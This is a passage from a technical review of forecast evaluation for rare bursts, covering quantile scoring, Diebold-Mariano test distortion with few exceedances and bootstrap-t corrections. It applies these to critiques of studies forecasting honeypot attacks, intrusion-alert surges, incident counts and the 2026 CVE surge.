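Quantile forecasts can mislead the test even when no variance is infinite. Take two forecasts $a<b$ of the quantile at level $\tau$. From the definition of the quantile score, the difference between their scores is

$$\text{QS}_\tau(a,y)-\text{QS}_\tau(b,y)=-(1-\tau)(b-a)+\big[\max(y-a,0)-\max(y-b,0)\big].$$

The first term depends only on the forecasts, so the evaluator knows it before the count arrives. The bracket is zero unless the count exceeds the lower forecast. When the bracket is zero, the lower forecast scores better by that known amount, and the outcome adds no information about which forecast is better. Coelho (2026), in *Comparing tail forecasts*, concludes that the effective sample size is the number of exceedances, not the number of periods.

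Suppose a security team compares two forecasts of the 99% quantile of its daily alerts, 150 and 200. On a day with 150 alerts or fewer, the forecast of 150 scores better by 0.5. On a day with more than 200, the forecast of 200 scores better by 49.5, enough to offset 99 of the quieter days. Daily counts should exceed a correct forecast on about 3.7 days a year, so the comparison depends on whether the year happened to contain two such days or six.

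If the count exceeds 200 on 1% of days and never falls between 150 and 200, the two forecasts have the same expected score. With $k$ exceedances in 365 days, the Diebold-Mariano statistic without covariances is

$$\text{DM}=\frac{k-3.65}{\sqrt{k\,(1-k/365)}}.$$

The gap between the forecasts cancels out of the test statistic, which is −2.65 with one exceedance and −1.17 with two. The test should significantly favour each forecast in 2.5% of years. Instead, it significantly favours the lower forecast in any year with at most one exceedance, which is 12% of years if the days are independent, and the higher forecast only in years with ten or more, which is about 0.4%.

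Coelho's simulations gave similar results for prediction intervals, which are scored by their width plus a penalty when the outcome falls outside them. One forecaster's intervals were 15% narrower than the correct ones, and the other's were wider than the correct ones by just enough to give both forecasters the same expected score. The table shows the percentage of tests on 99% intervals that significantly favoured the narrower ones. The nominal rate is 2.5%. A miss is an outcome outside the narrower interval. In the heavy-tailed version, outcomes had a tail index of 3 and a scale that changed from period to period.

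| Outcomes and number of periods | Expected misses | Standard test | Fixed-smoothing test | Bootstrap-t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, 250 | 7 | 12.0 | 10.8 | 0.8 |
| Heavy-tailed, 250 | 4 | 18.6 | 17.4 | 6.4 |
| Normal, 1,000 | 29 | 4.3 | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| Heavy-tailed, 1,000 | 16 | 8.9 | 8.3 | 1.1 |
| Normal, 4,000 | 115 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Heavy-tailed, 4,000 | 63 | 5.2 | 4.8 | 2.9 |

More data helps here, unlike in the simulations with infinite variance. The distortion comes from the rarity of misses, so it also occurs with normally distributed outcomes, though heavy tails make it worse.

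The fixed-smoothing test is a standard correction for short records. It targets the estimate of the long-run variance, which *ForeComp* (2026), a paper presenting a software package for such tests, identifies as the main source of distortion in small samples. The paper also notes that the choice of how many covariances to include can reverse the test's decision. The correction changed little in Coelho's simulations because the problem there was the skewness of the differences, with the narrower interval gaining slightly in most periods and losing heavily in a few.

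The test can even favour the worse forecaster. Bauer (2025), in *Evaluating financial tail risk forecasts*, simulated a year of 251 trading days and compared correct forecasts of the worst 1% of returns with forecasts from a normal distribution, which understates that risk. With constant volatility, the test significantly favoured the correct forecasts in 0.9% of the simulated years and the wrong ones in 3.8%. When volatility changed over time, the figures were 0.5% and 10.1%. With ten years of data and constant volatility, the test still favoured the correct forecasts in only 15.2% of simulations, and the wrong ones in 0.3%.

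Coelho proves that for some pairs of forecasts, any test with small error rates requires a minimum number of exceedances, and this minimum does not shrink as the quantile becomes more extreme. The number of periods must therefore grow in inverse proportion to the probability of an exceedance. When the record is likely to contain no exceedances, a test that stays within its nominal error rate has almost no power, and the extra rejections from the Diebold-Mariano test are errors.

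### The bootstrap-t correction

Bootstrap-t corrects for skewness by resampling. The evaluator draws $n$ periods at random from the record, with replacement, and computes their average score difference. The evaluator then subtracts the original record's average difference and divides by the resample's standard error, which gives one simulated value of the test statistic under the null hypothesis. Coelho repeated this 499 times and used the quantiles of these values in place of ±1.96. If neighbouring periods are dependent, the evaluator draws blocks of consecutive periods instead of single ones.

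In the alert example, a year with one exceedance gives a DM statistic of −2.65. About 37% of the resamples from that year contain no exceedance and give a statistic of negative infinity. Compared with those, −2.65 is not extreme, so the test no longer rejects. But in the 2.6% of years with no exceedance, the resamples have none either, and the test still favors the lower forecast.

Bootstrap-t falsely rejected in favour of the narrower interval at most 3.6% of the time in all of Coelho's designs except the one with only four expected misses. When there were plenty of misses, it detected real differences about as well as the standard test. It has no guarantee in small samples, and Bauer warns against relying on bootstrapped limits in short records, many of which do not represent the process that produced them. His warning is based partly on simulations that bootstrapped only the variance of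 the average difference, a method that does not correct for skewness as bootstrap-t does.

Coelho also offers a confidence interval for the average score difference that is guaranteed to remain valid however often the evaluator checks it. In simulations with forecast intervals that were too narrow or too wide, this method typically needed between 126 and 237 misses to identify the worse forecaster, whether the nominal coverage was 80% or 99.5%. At 3.7 exceedances a year, collecting 126 misses would take 34 years.

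To see whether the distortion matters in practice, Coelho compared six risk models on seven stock indices between 2000 and 2026. The models forecast the 2.5% quantile of daily returns and the average loss beyond it. He ran the Diebold-Mariano test on every pair of models in separate windows of 250 days and checked each significant result against the ranking over all the other days. The less cautious model was favoured in 73% of the significant results. Of those, 18.4% disagreed with the ranking over the other days, compared with 6.9% of the results that favoured the more cautious model. The gap of 11.5 points is uncertain (95% interval 1.7 to 19.7) because the indices move together and the same days enter many comparisons.

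With bootstrap-t, only 51% of significant results favoured the less cautious model, and the shares contradicted by other days were 12.9% and 9.5%. A contradiction does not prove that the result in the window was wrong, since the better model may change over time. But such changes would not obviously affect one side more than the other, whereas the scarcity of exceedances predicts that imbalance.

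None of this evidence comes from security data. The studies by Bauer and by Frederiksen and colleagues used simulations and financial data. Coelho added seven other series, including electricity prices, road traffic and the temperature of a transformer, and found the same weakening at extreme levels. When a comparison of 80% intervals was significant in the first half of a series, the difference always had the same direction in the second half. For 99% intervals, this happened only 90% of the time. Extending the results to attacks and incidents is a fairly safe inference for scarce exceedances, because the formula for the score difference holds for any outcome. It is less safe for infinite variance, because few estimates of the tail index exist for event counts and none exist for the score differences between forecasts of them.

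### Checks for an evaluator

The simplest check is to drop the period with the largest score difference for both forecasters and recompute the averages. In the 52-week example, this reverses the order. If a burst lasts several periods, all of them should be dropped. The ranking without the burst is no fairer than the one with it, because leaving out the highest counts favours low forecasts, just as scoring only the highest counts favours high ones. A reversal means that the burst favours one forecaster and the remaining periods favour the other, so the evaluator should publish both rankings.

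It also helps to report each period's share of the total difference, $d_t/\sum_s d_s$. In the example, the burst week's share is 114% and the other 51 weeks' combined share is −14%, so B's lead comes from a single week. For a long record, the evaluator can sort the periods by share and report how many of the winner's best periods must be removed before the ranking reverses.

Comparisons of quantile or interval forecasts should report the number of exceedances of the lower or narrower forecast. Coelho found that the standard test wrongly favoured the narrower interval at more than double the nominal rate in every design with fewer than 25 expected misses, and in some heavy-tailed designs with up to 63. Collecting 25 exceedances takes nearly seven years of daily counts at the 99% level and 250 days at the 90% level. In Bauer's simulations with constant volatility, moving from the 1% to the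 10% quantile raised the share of correct significant results over 251 days from 0.9% to 18.2% and lowered the share of wrong ones to 0.1%. However, a forecaster that is good at one quantile can be poor at the other.

The choice of test should depend on the problem with the record. Subsampling suits long records whose score differences appear to have a tail index between 1 and 2, with most of the extremes on one side. Bootstrap-t suits records with few exceedances, with resampling done in blocks if bursts come in runs. For moderately heavy tails with a finite variance, *A More Robust t-Test* (2020) develops another test that models the largest observations separately from the rest.

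Subsampling and bootstrap-t fail under different conditions. Yamashita notes that the usual bootstrap for time series assumes more than two finite moments, so it has no justification when the variance is infinite. Subsampling a year of daily data by the $1.5\sqrt n$ rule gives windows of 28 days, and about three quarters of them would contain no exceedance of a 99% quantile. If a record of a few hundred periods has both infinite variance and too few exceedances per window, neither test is reliable, and the evaluator can only report the scores, the shares and the number of exceedances without claiming significance.

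## Studies of attack traffic: honeypots and intrusion alerts

Sensors record attack traffic automatically around the clock, so forecasters get far longer series from it than from incidents confirmed by analysts. In *Predicting Cyber Attack Rates with Extreme Values* (2015), Zhan and colleagues compared forecasts of the number of attacks per hour on their honeypot of 166 addresses, over five periods of 18 to 80 days in 2010 and 2011. They traced two spikes in the third period to SSH scans, in which machines try to log in to remote servers, and one in the fifth to a flood of SIP invitations, the messages that set up internet phone calls.

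The same researchers forecast these counts in 2013 with a model called FARIMA. They blamed part of its error on the largest counts, and in the 2015 paper they try two ways of handling those counts.

### One hour ahead and one day ahead

FARIMA forecasts each count from a weighted sum of past counts and past errors. The weights on distant hours fade slowly, which suits a series whose hours remain correlated over long gaps. For forecasts one hour ahead, Zhan and colleagues added GARCH, which lets the variance of the errors change from hour to hour. In its simplest form,

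$$\sigma_t^2=\omega+a\,\varepsilon_{t-1}^2+b\,\sigma_{t-1}^2,$$

where $\varepsilon_{t-1}$ is the previous hour's error and $\omega$, $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. One large error therefore raises the expected size of the next. Usually this only widens the forecast distribution, but here the expected count also depends on $\sigma_t$, so a spike can shift the point forecast for the following hour. The model uses nothing but past counts, so it cannot anticipate a spike that follows an ordinary hour.

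For 24 hours ahead, the researchers used extreme value theory, which ignores ordinary hours and describes only the counts above a high threshold $u$. Under fairly general conditions, the amount by which a count passes such a threshold approximately follows a generalized Pareto distribution,

$$P(X-u>x\mid X>u)=\left(1+\frac{\xi x}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi},$$

where $\sigma$ sets the scale and $\xi$, if positive, is one divided by the tail index. Multiplying by the probability $\zeta$ of passing the threshold at all gives the probability of any larger count. Setting that product to $1/m$ gives the return level, the count that the series exceeds once in $m$ hours on average:

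$$x_m=u+\frac{\sigma}{\xi}\left[(m\zeta)^\xi-1\right].$$

In Period III the threshold was the 90% quantile, so $\zeta=0.1$. The fitted values were $\xi=0.36$ and $\sigma=3{,}778$. With $m=24$, the return level is about 3,900 attacks above the threshold. The return level is not a forecast of the day's maximum, which can be far higher.

Zhan and colleagues forecast a return level of about 33,000 attacks per hour for each of the last five days of Period III. On four of those days the busiest hour stayed below that level, and on the other it reached 92,379. They used a binomial test on the number of hours above the return levels, and counted the forecasts as accurate if the p-value was above 0.05. Five such hours are expected in 120, but any number from one to nine passes the test. The p-value of 0.07 for Period III corresponds to a single hour above the level. The result would have been the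 same whether that hour had brought 34,000 attacks or a million. They also tried four versions of the model and kept the one with the highest p-value, which makes passing even easier.

### What the accuracy figures hide

The 2015 paper's main result is an accuracy of 86.2%, 87.9% and 86.0% in the first three periods, against 82.1%, 78.3% and 70.2% for FARIMA alone. Accuracy is defined as 100% minus the ratio of totals known as WAPE or PMAD. Zhan and colleagues computed it over all test hours, not separately for the extreme hours, but they listed the highest count and the highest one-hour-ahead forecast for each of the last five days. The final column below gives the result of applying the same formula to those five pairs.

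| Period | Days | FARIMA, accuracy | FARIMA+GARCH, accuracy | FARIMA+GARCH, accuracy on five daily maxima |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 47 | 82.1% | 86.2% | 90.7% |
| II | 18 | 78.3% | 87.9% | 87.8% |
| III | 54 | 70.2% | 86.0% | 90.2% |
| IV | 21 | 45.2% | 66.1% | 84.5% |
| V | 80 | 48.3% | 62.2% | 44.2% |

The researchers describe Periods IV and V as failures and suspect that the cause is statistical patterns their model does not include. In Period IV the model came close to the daily peaks but did badly in other hours, as the researchers noted. In Period V each of the five days had an hour with more than 100,000 attacks, but no forecast exceeded 55,007. A team that used the forecasts to plan its capacity would have managed in Period IV and been overwhelmed in Period V, although the accuracies over all hours are only four points apart.

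Good agreement on daily maxima is weak evidence that a model can predict bursts, though. A forecast that always repeated the previous hour's count would match the day's maximum exactly unless that maximum fell in the last hour, but it would be an hour late for every burst. On the day with 92,379 attacks, the highest forecast was 77,747, but the maxima don't show whether that forecast was for the hour of the burst or the hour after. Neither paper uses repetition of the last count as a benchmark, which would have helped to answer this.

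Such a burst barely changes accuracy over all hours. If the 120 test hours averaged about 20,000 attacks, as Period III did as a whole, they contained some 2.4 million attacks, and forecasting 20,000 for the hour with 92,379 would have lowered accuracy by only 3 percentage points. If the forecasts for the other hours were each off by 14%, that same miss would have added more than five times as much to the mean squared error as all the other hours together.

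The gain over FARIMA is also less certain than it looks. The 2015 paper takes its FARIMA figures from Zhan and colleagues' earlier paper, which scored forecasts for the second half of each period. It scores the new model on only roughly the last 120 hours, although it describes the two procedures as consistent. In Period III, the second half includes a spike of SSH traffic in hour 1,237 that the last 120 hours leave out, so the reported improvement of 15.8 points reflects both a better model and an easier test. When the researchers fitted both models to the same hours, adding GARCH lowered the percentage error by 2.2, 1.0 and 4.3 points in the first three periods. These errors are on the data used to fit the models, so they do not measure forecasting accuracy, but they suggest a much smaller gain.

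Choosing a model after seeing the test hours also makes it look more accurate than it is. Zhan and colleagues ran four versions of FARIMA+GARCH and reported the one with the lowest test error. They chose the main competing model, a hidden Markov model, in the same way from nine versions, so that comparison is fairer. A hidden Markov model assumes that the series switches between a few unobserved states. FARIMA+GARCH had the lower error in all five periods one hour ahead, by between 0.8 and 21.2 percentage points, but the hidden Markov model was better in Periods I and II seven and ten hours ahead. Some of these differences are probably noise. In Period V, FARIMA+GARCH had an error of 37.8% one hour ahead and only 28.8% ten hours ahead, which is hard to explain unless chance had a large effect on errors measured over so few test hours.

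The 2013 paper also used a second measure that suits defenders better. It counts only the hours in which the forecast was too low and divides the shortfall by the attacks in those hours. In Period I, FARIMA had an overall error of 17.9%, against 44.6% for ARMA, a similar model without the long memory. On the underestimates alone, ARMA was slightly better, with 15.7% against 17.3%. The two measures also ranked the models in opposite orders in Periods III and V. The 2015 paper dropped the second measure, so it cannot show whether GARCH reduced the errors that leave a team short of capacity.

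### Deep-learning successors

*A deep learning framework for predicting cyber attacks rates* (2019) applied a recurrent neural network, which processes a series step by step and retains information from earlier steps, to the same five periods and again tested it on the last 120 hours. It reports MSE, mean absolute error, PMAD and MAPE. PMAD and MAPE were both below 5% in every period except IV, where they were about 17% and 27%. Refitting the network after every 20 hours lowered the period IV errors to 10% and 13%.

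The network nevertheless missed the extreme value in Period III. Its error could still be below 5%, because the miss adds only about 3 percentage points. The improvement in Period V, from 37.8% to under 5%, is harder to interpret. The network processes its input both forwards and backwards, so the comparison is valid only if the input always ended before the hour being forecast.

Neural networks trained on squared error produce a single forecast, which doesn't indicate how far the next hour's count could exceed it. *Modeling Multivariate Cyber Risks* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2021) therefore combines a network with extreme value theory. The network forecasts the expected count, and a generalized Pareto distribution describes the largest tenth of its residuals (counts minus forecasts). Adding a high quantile of the residuals to the point forecast gives a high quantile of the count.

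They tested this on nine cloud honeypots around the world, which recorded 451,581 attacks between March and September 2013. The benchmark was a vector autoregression, which forecasts each site from recent counts at all nine. The table shows three of the sites over the last 512 hours.

| Site | MAPE, network | MAPE, benchmark | MSE, network | MSE, benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 17.6% | 23.7% | 29.5 | 34.4 |
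| SA | 32.5% | 46.4% | 23.8 | 14.6 |
| Tokyo | 67.3% | 107.1% | 230,566 | 321,396 |

The network had the lower MAPE at all nine sites and the lower MSE at eight. At the ninth, labelled SA, its MAPE was much lower than the benchmark's, but its MSE was more than 60% higher. A few large misses could produce this pattern, though Wu and colleagues do not investigate it.

They attribute the enormous MSE at Tokyo mainly to one extreme observation. A single miss of about 10,900 attacks would be enough to produce the network's MSE there. The other eight sites had MSEs between 12 and 35, so Tokyo accounts for 99.9% of the total across sites. A ranking of the models by average MSE over all nine sites would therefore depend almost entirely on Tokyo, and largely on one hour there. For daily totals, Wu and colleagues computed the MSE on logarithms instead, and Tokyo's share of the total was about a third.

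Wu and colleagues checked the quantiles by counting how often total attacks across all nine sites exceeded them. The total exceeded the 98% quantile nine times, with ten expected. But a test that also considers timing gave a p-value of 0.024, which suggests that the exceedances were not independent. A plausible reason is that the model's residual distribution, unlike GARCH's, does not widen in turbulent hours. On a second dataset, part of Zhan and colleagues' Period I, the counts exceeded the 99% quantile four times in 223 hours. About two were expected, but with so few exceedances the forecasts still passed the test. On real data, Wu and colleagues compared only the point forecasts with the benchmark, so their results do not rank the models' tail forecasts.

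*A Hybrid Deep Learning Method for Network Attack Prediction* (2022) combines several neural components with a filter that smooths the series. Smoothing flattens bursts, so errors measured against smoothed counts would not be comparable with errors measured against the original counts. In *Cyber Attacks Against Enterprise Networks* (2023), Sun, Xu and colleagues applied a model related to FARIMA+GARCH to weekly confirmed attacks. They tested its whole distribution and its 95% quantile, and used no percentage error. They considered their 366 weeks too few for an extreme value analysis.

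### Forecasting whether alerts will surge

Gurjar and Camp (2026), in *Predicting Tail-Risk Escalation in IDS Alert Time Series*, forecast whether intrusion alerts would pass a high level in the next 30 minutes, instead of forecasting the number of alerts. A yes-or-no forecast is closer to what a team needs when deciding whether to call in another analyst, and its score doesn't depend on how far a burst exceeds that level.

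Their data are 251 million alerts from 120 sensors on the network of a large US public university, recorded between December 6, 2024 and February 2, 2025. The average was about 4,300 alerts a minute and the maximum 104,720. They smoothed the number of alerts $N_t$ in each minute into an intensity,

$$\lambda_t=0.3\,N_t+0.7\,\lambda_{t-1},$$

and computed two more quantities from it, both borrowed from finance. Momentum is the latest change in intensity divided by its standard deviation over five minutes, and volatility is the standard deviation of momentum over five minutes. From these three numbers, a model built from many small decision trees predicts whether the intensity will reach its 95th percentile at any time in the next half hour.

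The researchers split their data more carefully than was done in the honeypot studies. They fitted a separate model for each severity class on data up to January 15 and tested it on the remaining 18 days. They calculated the percentile from the fitting period alone and removed 30 minutes of data on either side of the boundary between the two periods. In the table, precision is the share of alarms that were correct, and recall is the share of positive minutes (those with a surge in the next 30 minutes) for which the model raised an alarm. The last column can be calculated from the other three.

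| Severity | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Accuracy of never raising an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 99.3% | 93.5% | 92.7% | 95% |
| Major | 99.6% | 96.8% | 88.6% | 97% |
| Minor | 99.6% | 95.5% | 98.5% | 94% |
| Informational | 99.0% | 93.3% | 97.4% | 89% |

For alerts of unknown severity, recall was only 69%.

The high precision and recall combine two tasks of very different difficulty, because a minute counts as positive both when a surge starts and when one continues. Smoothing limits the fall in intensity to 30% per minute, so once the intensity is 43% above the threshold, it is certain to be above it in the next minute too, even if no further alert arrives.

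If an isolated surge keeps the intensity above the threshold for four hours, 269 minutes count as positive, namely the 30 before the surge and the first 239 of its 240. A rule that raises an alarm whenever the intensity is already above the threshold correctly flags 239 of them, a recall of 89%, with one false alarm, yet it never warns of a surge before it begins. Gurjar and Camp do not report this rule's score on their data or separate the start of a surge from its continuation, so their results cannot show how much early warning the model provides.

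The test period also has far fewer surges than minutes. Of its about 26,000 minutes, roughly 700 were positive for major alerts, according to the reported figures. Each isolated surge adds at least 30 positive minutes, so those 700 minutes can come from at most about 24 separate surges.

The paper has several inconsistencies. The abstract gives an accuracy of about 91%, which is lower than the accuracy for any class in the results. The alerts listed by class add up to 368 million instead of 251 million. According to the text, intensity is by far the most important input, but the caption of the table comparing inputs cites momentum and volatility. These inconsistencies matter most for the claim that momentum and volatility reveal a coming surge, because that claim depends on the comparison of inputs.

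Gurjar and Camp acknowledge that they tested only one threshold, the 95th percentile. This threshold is modest, since the intensity is at or above it for an average of 72 minutes a day in the fitting period. A team could use the forecast to schedule breaks but would learn little from it about the rare minute with 100,000 alerts. They suggest trying the 99th percentile, which would produce even fewer separate surges.

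### Many hours, few bursts and one place

The honeypot comparisons have the same shortage of bursts. The five periods contain 5,367 hours, or about 224 days, but the test stretches cover only about 25 days. In Periods I, III and IV, the busiest hour came before the test began, so the comparison left out the largest burst. The 2019 network was then tested on the same hours, for which earlier results were already known. Each reuse makes it more likely that a new model will fit the peculiarities of those hours, and a handful of bursts is too few to detect such overfitting.

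The counts at the 166 addresses are not independent, because one scan can hit many neighbouring addresses in the same hour. Most individual addresses were hard to forecast. Zhan and colleagues made FARIMA forecasts ten hours ahead for addresses whose counts had long memory. Average accuracy was at least 70% for 29 of 152 such addresses in Period I and for 9 of 382 in the other periods. Individual series can also have heavier tails than the total. Of 2,880 series, each for one port on one address, 59 had an estimated tail index between 1 and 2, which implies an infinite variance.

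A different honeypot might have produced a different ranking. *Descriptor* (2026) presents 72 hours of attacks on cloud honeypots in several regions. In that dataset, Dionaea, which was also one of the four programs on Zhan and colleagues' network, recorded short, intense bursts. SentryPeer recorded broad activity during the day, and Cowrie recorded fairly uniform probing. A model that adapts quickly after a spike may suit one of these series and do badly on another.

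Counting every connection as an attack, even one that never completed, also makes the bursts larger. In Period I, the busiest hour at any one address had 14,403 attacks by this definition. When Zhan and colleagues counted each attacker only once per address, the maximum was 432.

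## Studies of recorded incidents and software vulnerabilities

Incidents confirmed by analysts include few false alarms, but the records are short. Bakdash and colleagues studied malware reports with only 366 weekly counts, which are strongly overdispersed. They identified bursts with Kleinberg's method, which assumes that the average rate of events switches between distinct levels and infers the current level from the gaps between events. The method classed 28 weeks as bursts and another 8 as stronger bursts, together about 10% of the record.

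They then compared a Bayesian state space model with AR(1), which forecasts each count as a linear function of the previous one. The state space model assumes that the counts follow a negative binomial distribution around an unobserved level that changes from week to week.

| Error measure and weeks | State space model | AR(1) |
|---|---|---|
| MAE, all 366 weeks | 5.43 | 8.67 |
| MAE, 8 strongest burst weeks | 25.46 | 37.81 |
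| RMSE, all 366 weeks | 8.27 | 13.04 |
| RMSE, 8 strongest burst weeks | 30.53 | 47.01 |
| RMSE, 28 other burst weeks | 16.67 | 21.64 |

The total squared error over a group of weeks is the number of weeks times the squared RMSE. For the state space model, the 8 strongest weeks contribute $8\times30.53^2\approx7{,}457$ to a total of $366\times8.27^2\approx25{,}032$, or 30%. The same calculation gives the other shares. The inputs are rounded, but this changes each share by less than a percentage point.

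| Share of the total error | State space model | AR(1) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error, 8 strongest burst weeks | 30% | 28% |
| Squared error, all 36 burst weeks | 61% | 50% |
| Absolute error, 8 strongest burst weeks | 10% | 10% |

The state space model has smaller errors in burst weeks, but bursts make up a larger share of its total squared error because its advantage is even greater in ordinary weeks, where its RMSE works out to 5.4 against 9.8. As a model improves in ordinary weeks, its MSE depends more on the bursts.

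Even so, the state space model ranks first on every measure that Bakdash and colleagues report, both over all weeks and within each group of burst weeks. About 58% of its lead in squared error comes from the 330 ordinary weeks, so it would still rank first without the bursts.

The bursts matter more in the comparison between AR(1) and AR(3), which uses the three previous counts. Their overall RMSEs are almost equal, at 13.04 and 12.98. By the same calculation, AR(3)'s MSE in ordinary weeks was about 14% lower than AR(1)'s, but its larger errors in both groups of burst weeks cancelled nearly all of that advantage.

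Bakdash and colleagues describe the state space model's accuracy in the strongest bursts as very poor on every measure except symmetric percentage error, which gives an accuracy of 78% in weeks when the model missed by 25 events on average. They probably divided each miss by the sum of the forecast and the count instead of by the average of the two, which halves the error. For ordinary MAPE, they had to leave out three weeks with no events.

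### Errors on the data used for fitting

These figures probably overstate how well either model would forecast. Bakdash and colleagues call the state space results one-week-ahead predictions, but they describe no separate test period and refer to a "fitted trend line". Before fitting AR(1), they removed a trend and a jump at week 83, both estimated from the whole record. They leave out-of-sample tests to future work.

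The state space model's MSE is 60% below AR(1)'s, which is another reason for doubt because both models rely on recent counts. The simplest state space model, in which a hidden level depends on its previous value and is observed with noise, gives the same forecasts as ARMA(1,1), which combines the last count with the last error. Bakdash and colleagues treat ARMA(1,1) as equivalent to AR(1) on these data. A negative binomial distribution might account for some of the gain. But a state space model fitted to the full record can also use each week's count to estimate that week's level, so its fitted values would follow bursts that it could not have forecast. The weekly counts and the code are public, so anyone could repeat the comparison on held-out weeks.

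A smaller example shows how ranking methods by their errors on the fitting data can determine the result in advance. McRee (2023), in *Exploratory Data Analysis with CISSM Cyber Attacks Database*, compared three methods on 109 monthly counts of one class of attack, taken from a University of Maryland database of publicly reported incidents.

| Method | RMSE | MAE | MASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last count | 20.5 | 15.4 | 0.62 |
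| Exponential smoothing | 18.8 | 13.9 | 0.90 |
| ARIMA(2,1,1) | 18.2 | 13.6 | 0.55 |

McRee concluded that ARIMA was most likely to give the best forecast. However, the RMSEs in the table were measured on the same data used for fitting, and each method includes the one above it as a special case. Exponential smoothing with all its weight on the latest count repeats that count, and ARIMA(2,1,1) reduces to exponential smoothing when two of its coefficients are zero. Because fitting chooses parameters to make the squared errors small, the RMSEs would fall in this order, or very nearly, for almost any series.

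Exponential smoothing ranks last by MASE, although its MAE is lower than that of repeating the last count, because the methods' errors were divided by different denominators. Dividing each MAE by its MASE gives a denominator of 15.4 for exponential smoothing and 24.8 for the other two methods. McRee passed the counts to the smoothing function without their dates, so the software apparently used the average change from one month to the next. For the other methods, it used the change from the same month a year earlier.

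The methods' forecasts also differ far more than their scores do. For the next month, repeating the last count gives 23 attacks and exponential smoothing gives 44, although their RMSEs differ by only 8%.

### Sightings of individual vulnerabilities

Count series for individual software vulnerabilities are even shorter and burstier. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2025), in *Modeling Sparse and Bursty Vulnerability Sightings*, tried to forecast how often a vulnerability would appear in sources such as exploit databases, scanner templates and social media posts. Many vulnerabilities have only 10 to 30 days of data, and most of those days have few or no sightings, with a sudden spike before or after them.

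They first tried SARIMAX, a version of ARIMA that can account for seasonal patterns and outside data, in this case an automated estimate of the flaw's severity. Spikes dominated the fit. The model treated them as part of a trend and sometimes forecast a negative number of sightings.

An early burst can make a straight-line trend forecast a negative count. Suppose a flaw has 40 sightings on the first day, then 20, 10, 5, 3, 2, 1, 1, 0 and 0. The least-squares line through these counts falls by about 3.4 a day and forecasts about −10 sightings on the eleventh day, although the last four counts are all 0 or 1. Most of the slope comes from the first two days.

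Taking the logarithm of the count plus 1 reduced the problem, since a forecast converted back from that scale cannot be below −1. But converting back also turns moderate uncertainty into very wide intervals. If the forecast is 10 sightings and the interval extends 3 units either way on the log scale, its upper limit is about 220, and with 6 units it is over 4,400. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found intervals that spanned many orders of magnitude. Adding the severity estimate helped little because the estimate hardly changes from day to day.

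Poisson regression gave more plausible results. It usually models the logarithm of the expected count as a straight line, which keeps the forecast positive but makes any rising trend exponential. When the researchers withheld all observations of one flaw after November 1, 2025 and forecast them, the model predicted more sightings than occurred. They suggest using exponential decay when sightings have recently been falling and logistic growth, which levels off at a maximum, when they have been rising.

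Bonhomme and Dulaunoy support these recommendations with plots for three vulnerabilities and report no error scores. The plots are enough to reject a method that forecasts negative counts, but not to show whether exponential decay beats Poisson regression on average or how often the switching rule picks the wrong curve. The rule is most likely to fail near a peak, when the recent trend is still upward. The paper is dated November 5, so the forecasts from November 1 could be checked against only a few days of data. Three vulnerabilities chosen as illustrations are also weak evidence of how the methods perform on the thousands that never have a burst.

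### Yearly totals and the surge of 2026

Totals across all vulnerabilities are much easier to model because they contain thousands of events a month. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme assigns identifiers to published software flaws, and the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a non-profit, forecasts how many identifiers will appear each year. Its February forecast for 2026 had a median of 59,427 and a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673, according to DRJ's *FIRST Releases 2026 Vulnerability Report, Projecting Record-Breaking Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures* (2026).

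The interval is symmetric on a logarithmic scale, because the median is exactly the geometric mean of the two limits, although FIRST calls it asymmetric. This suggests a log-normal distribution whose logarithm has a standard deviation of about 0.42. Under that distribution, the total has about a 10% chance of exceeding 100,000 and about a one-in-three chance of falling below 50,000, even though FIRST announced that 2026 will be the first year to exceed 50,000.

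FIRST chose the wide interval in response to what happened in 2025. Computer Weekly reports that the 2025 total reached 49,972 and passed the upper limit of that year's interval on December 31. FIRST still cites its 7.48% MAPE for 2025 as evidence of reliability. A point forecast can be close in percentage terms even when its interval is too narrow.

In 2026 the total far exceeded the median. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reports that by mid-November the security company VulnCheck had counted more than 100,000 new vulnerabilities, over twice the total for 2025. By December 5, Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities*, a dataset built from the CVE programme's records, contained 109,348 for the year, which is still inside FIRST's interval. At November's average of 574 a day, the total will pass the interval's upper limit around December 20 and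 end the year near 124,000.

The rise has lasted so far, whereas a burst would have subsided. The monthly average in 2025 was just under 4,000, and the monthly total has grown every month since April 2026. The table compares monthly totals from Epoch AI with forecasts from *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026). Gamblin, who also co-wrote the FIRST forecast, made these forecasts at the start of May by applying exponential smoothing to daily counts up to the end of April.

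| Month of 2026 | Forecast made in May | Actual total | Previous month's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 5,326 | 6,824 | 5,649 |
| June | 5,498 | 7,815 | 6,824 |
| July | 5,761 | 9,756 | 7,815 |
| August | 5,499 | 12,252 | 9,756 |
| September | 5,736 | 14,922 | 12,252 |
| October | 5,784 | 17,001 | 14,922 |
| November | 5,593 | 17,223 | 17,001 |

Over these seven months, the May forecasts have an RMSE of about 7,700. Repeating the previous month's total would have given an RMSE of about 1,850 and a smaller error in every month. The comparison is unfair to the May forecasts because the repeated totals use newer data. Still, repeating the last count reduced the error here, whereas after an isolated burst it adds a second large miss. At the first high count, a forecaster cannot know whether it is an isolated burst or the start of a sustained rise.

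The largest error also matters less here than in a burst. November accounts for about a third of the May forecasts' squared error, and dropping it would leave the ranking unchanged. However, the seven misses in the same direction all follow from one change that did not show in the data up to April, so they are not seven independent pieces of evidence against exponential smoothing.

The rise may turn out to be a long burst. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports that researchers at Cisco Talos expect the surge to level off once AI models have worked through old code. Monthly totals could even fall if the stock of old flaws runs out. FIRST's February outlook gave median forecasts of 51,018 for 2027 and 53,289 for 2028, with an upper limit of almost 193,000 for 2028. A full year at November's rate would total about 207,000, which is above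 that limit.

### What one yearly total can prove

A correct 90% interval misses the total about one year in ten, so a final total of 124,000 would be weak evidence against FIRST's method. Under the log-normal distribution above, a total at least that high had a probability of about 4%. A total just inside the upper limit would also be weak evidence for the method, because a total is likely to fall inside an interval whose upper limit is nearly four times its lower limit.

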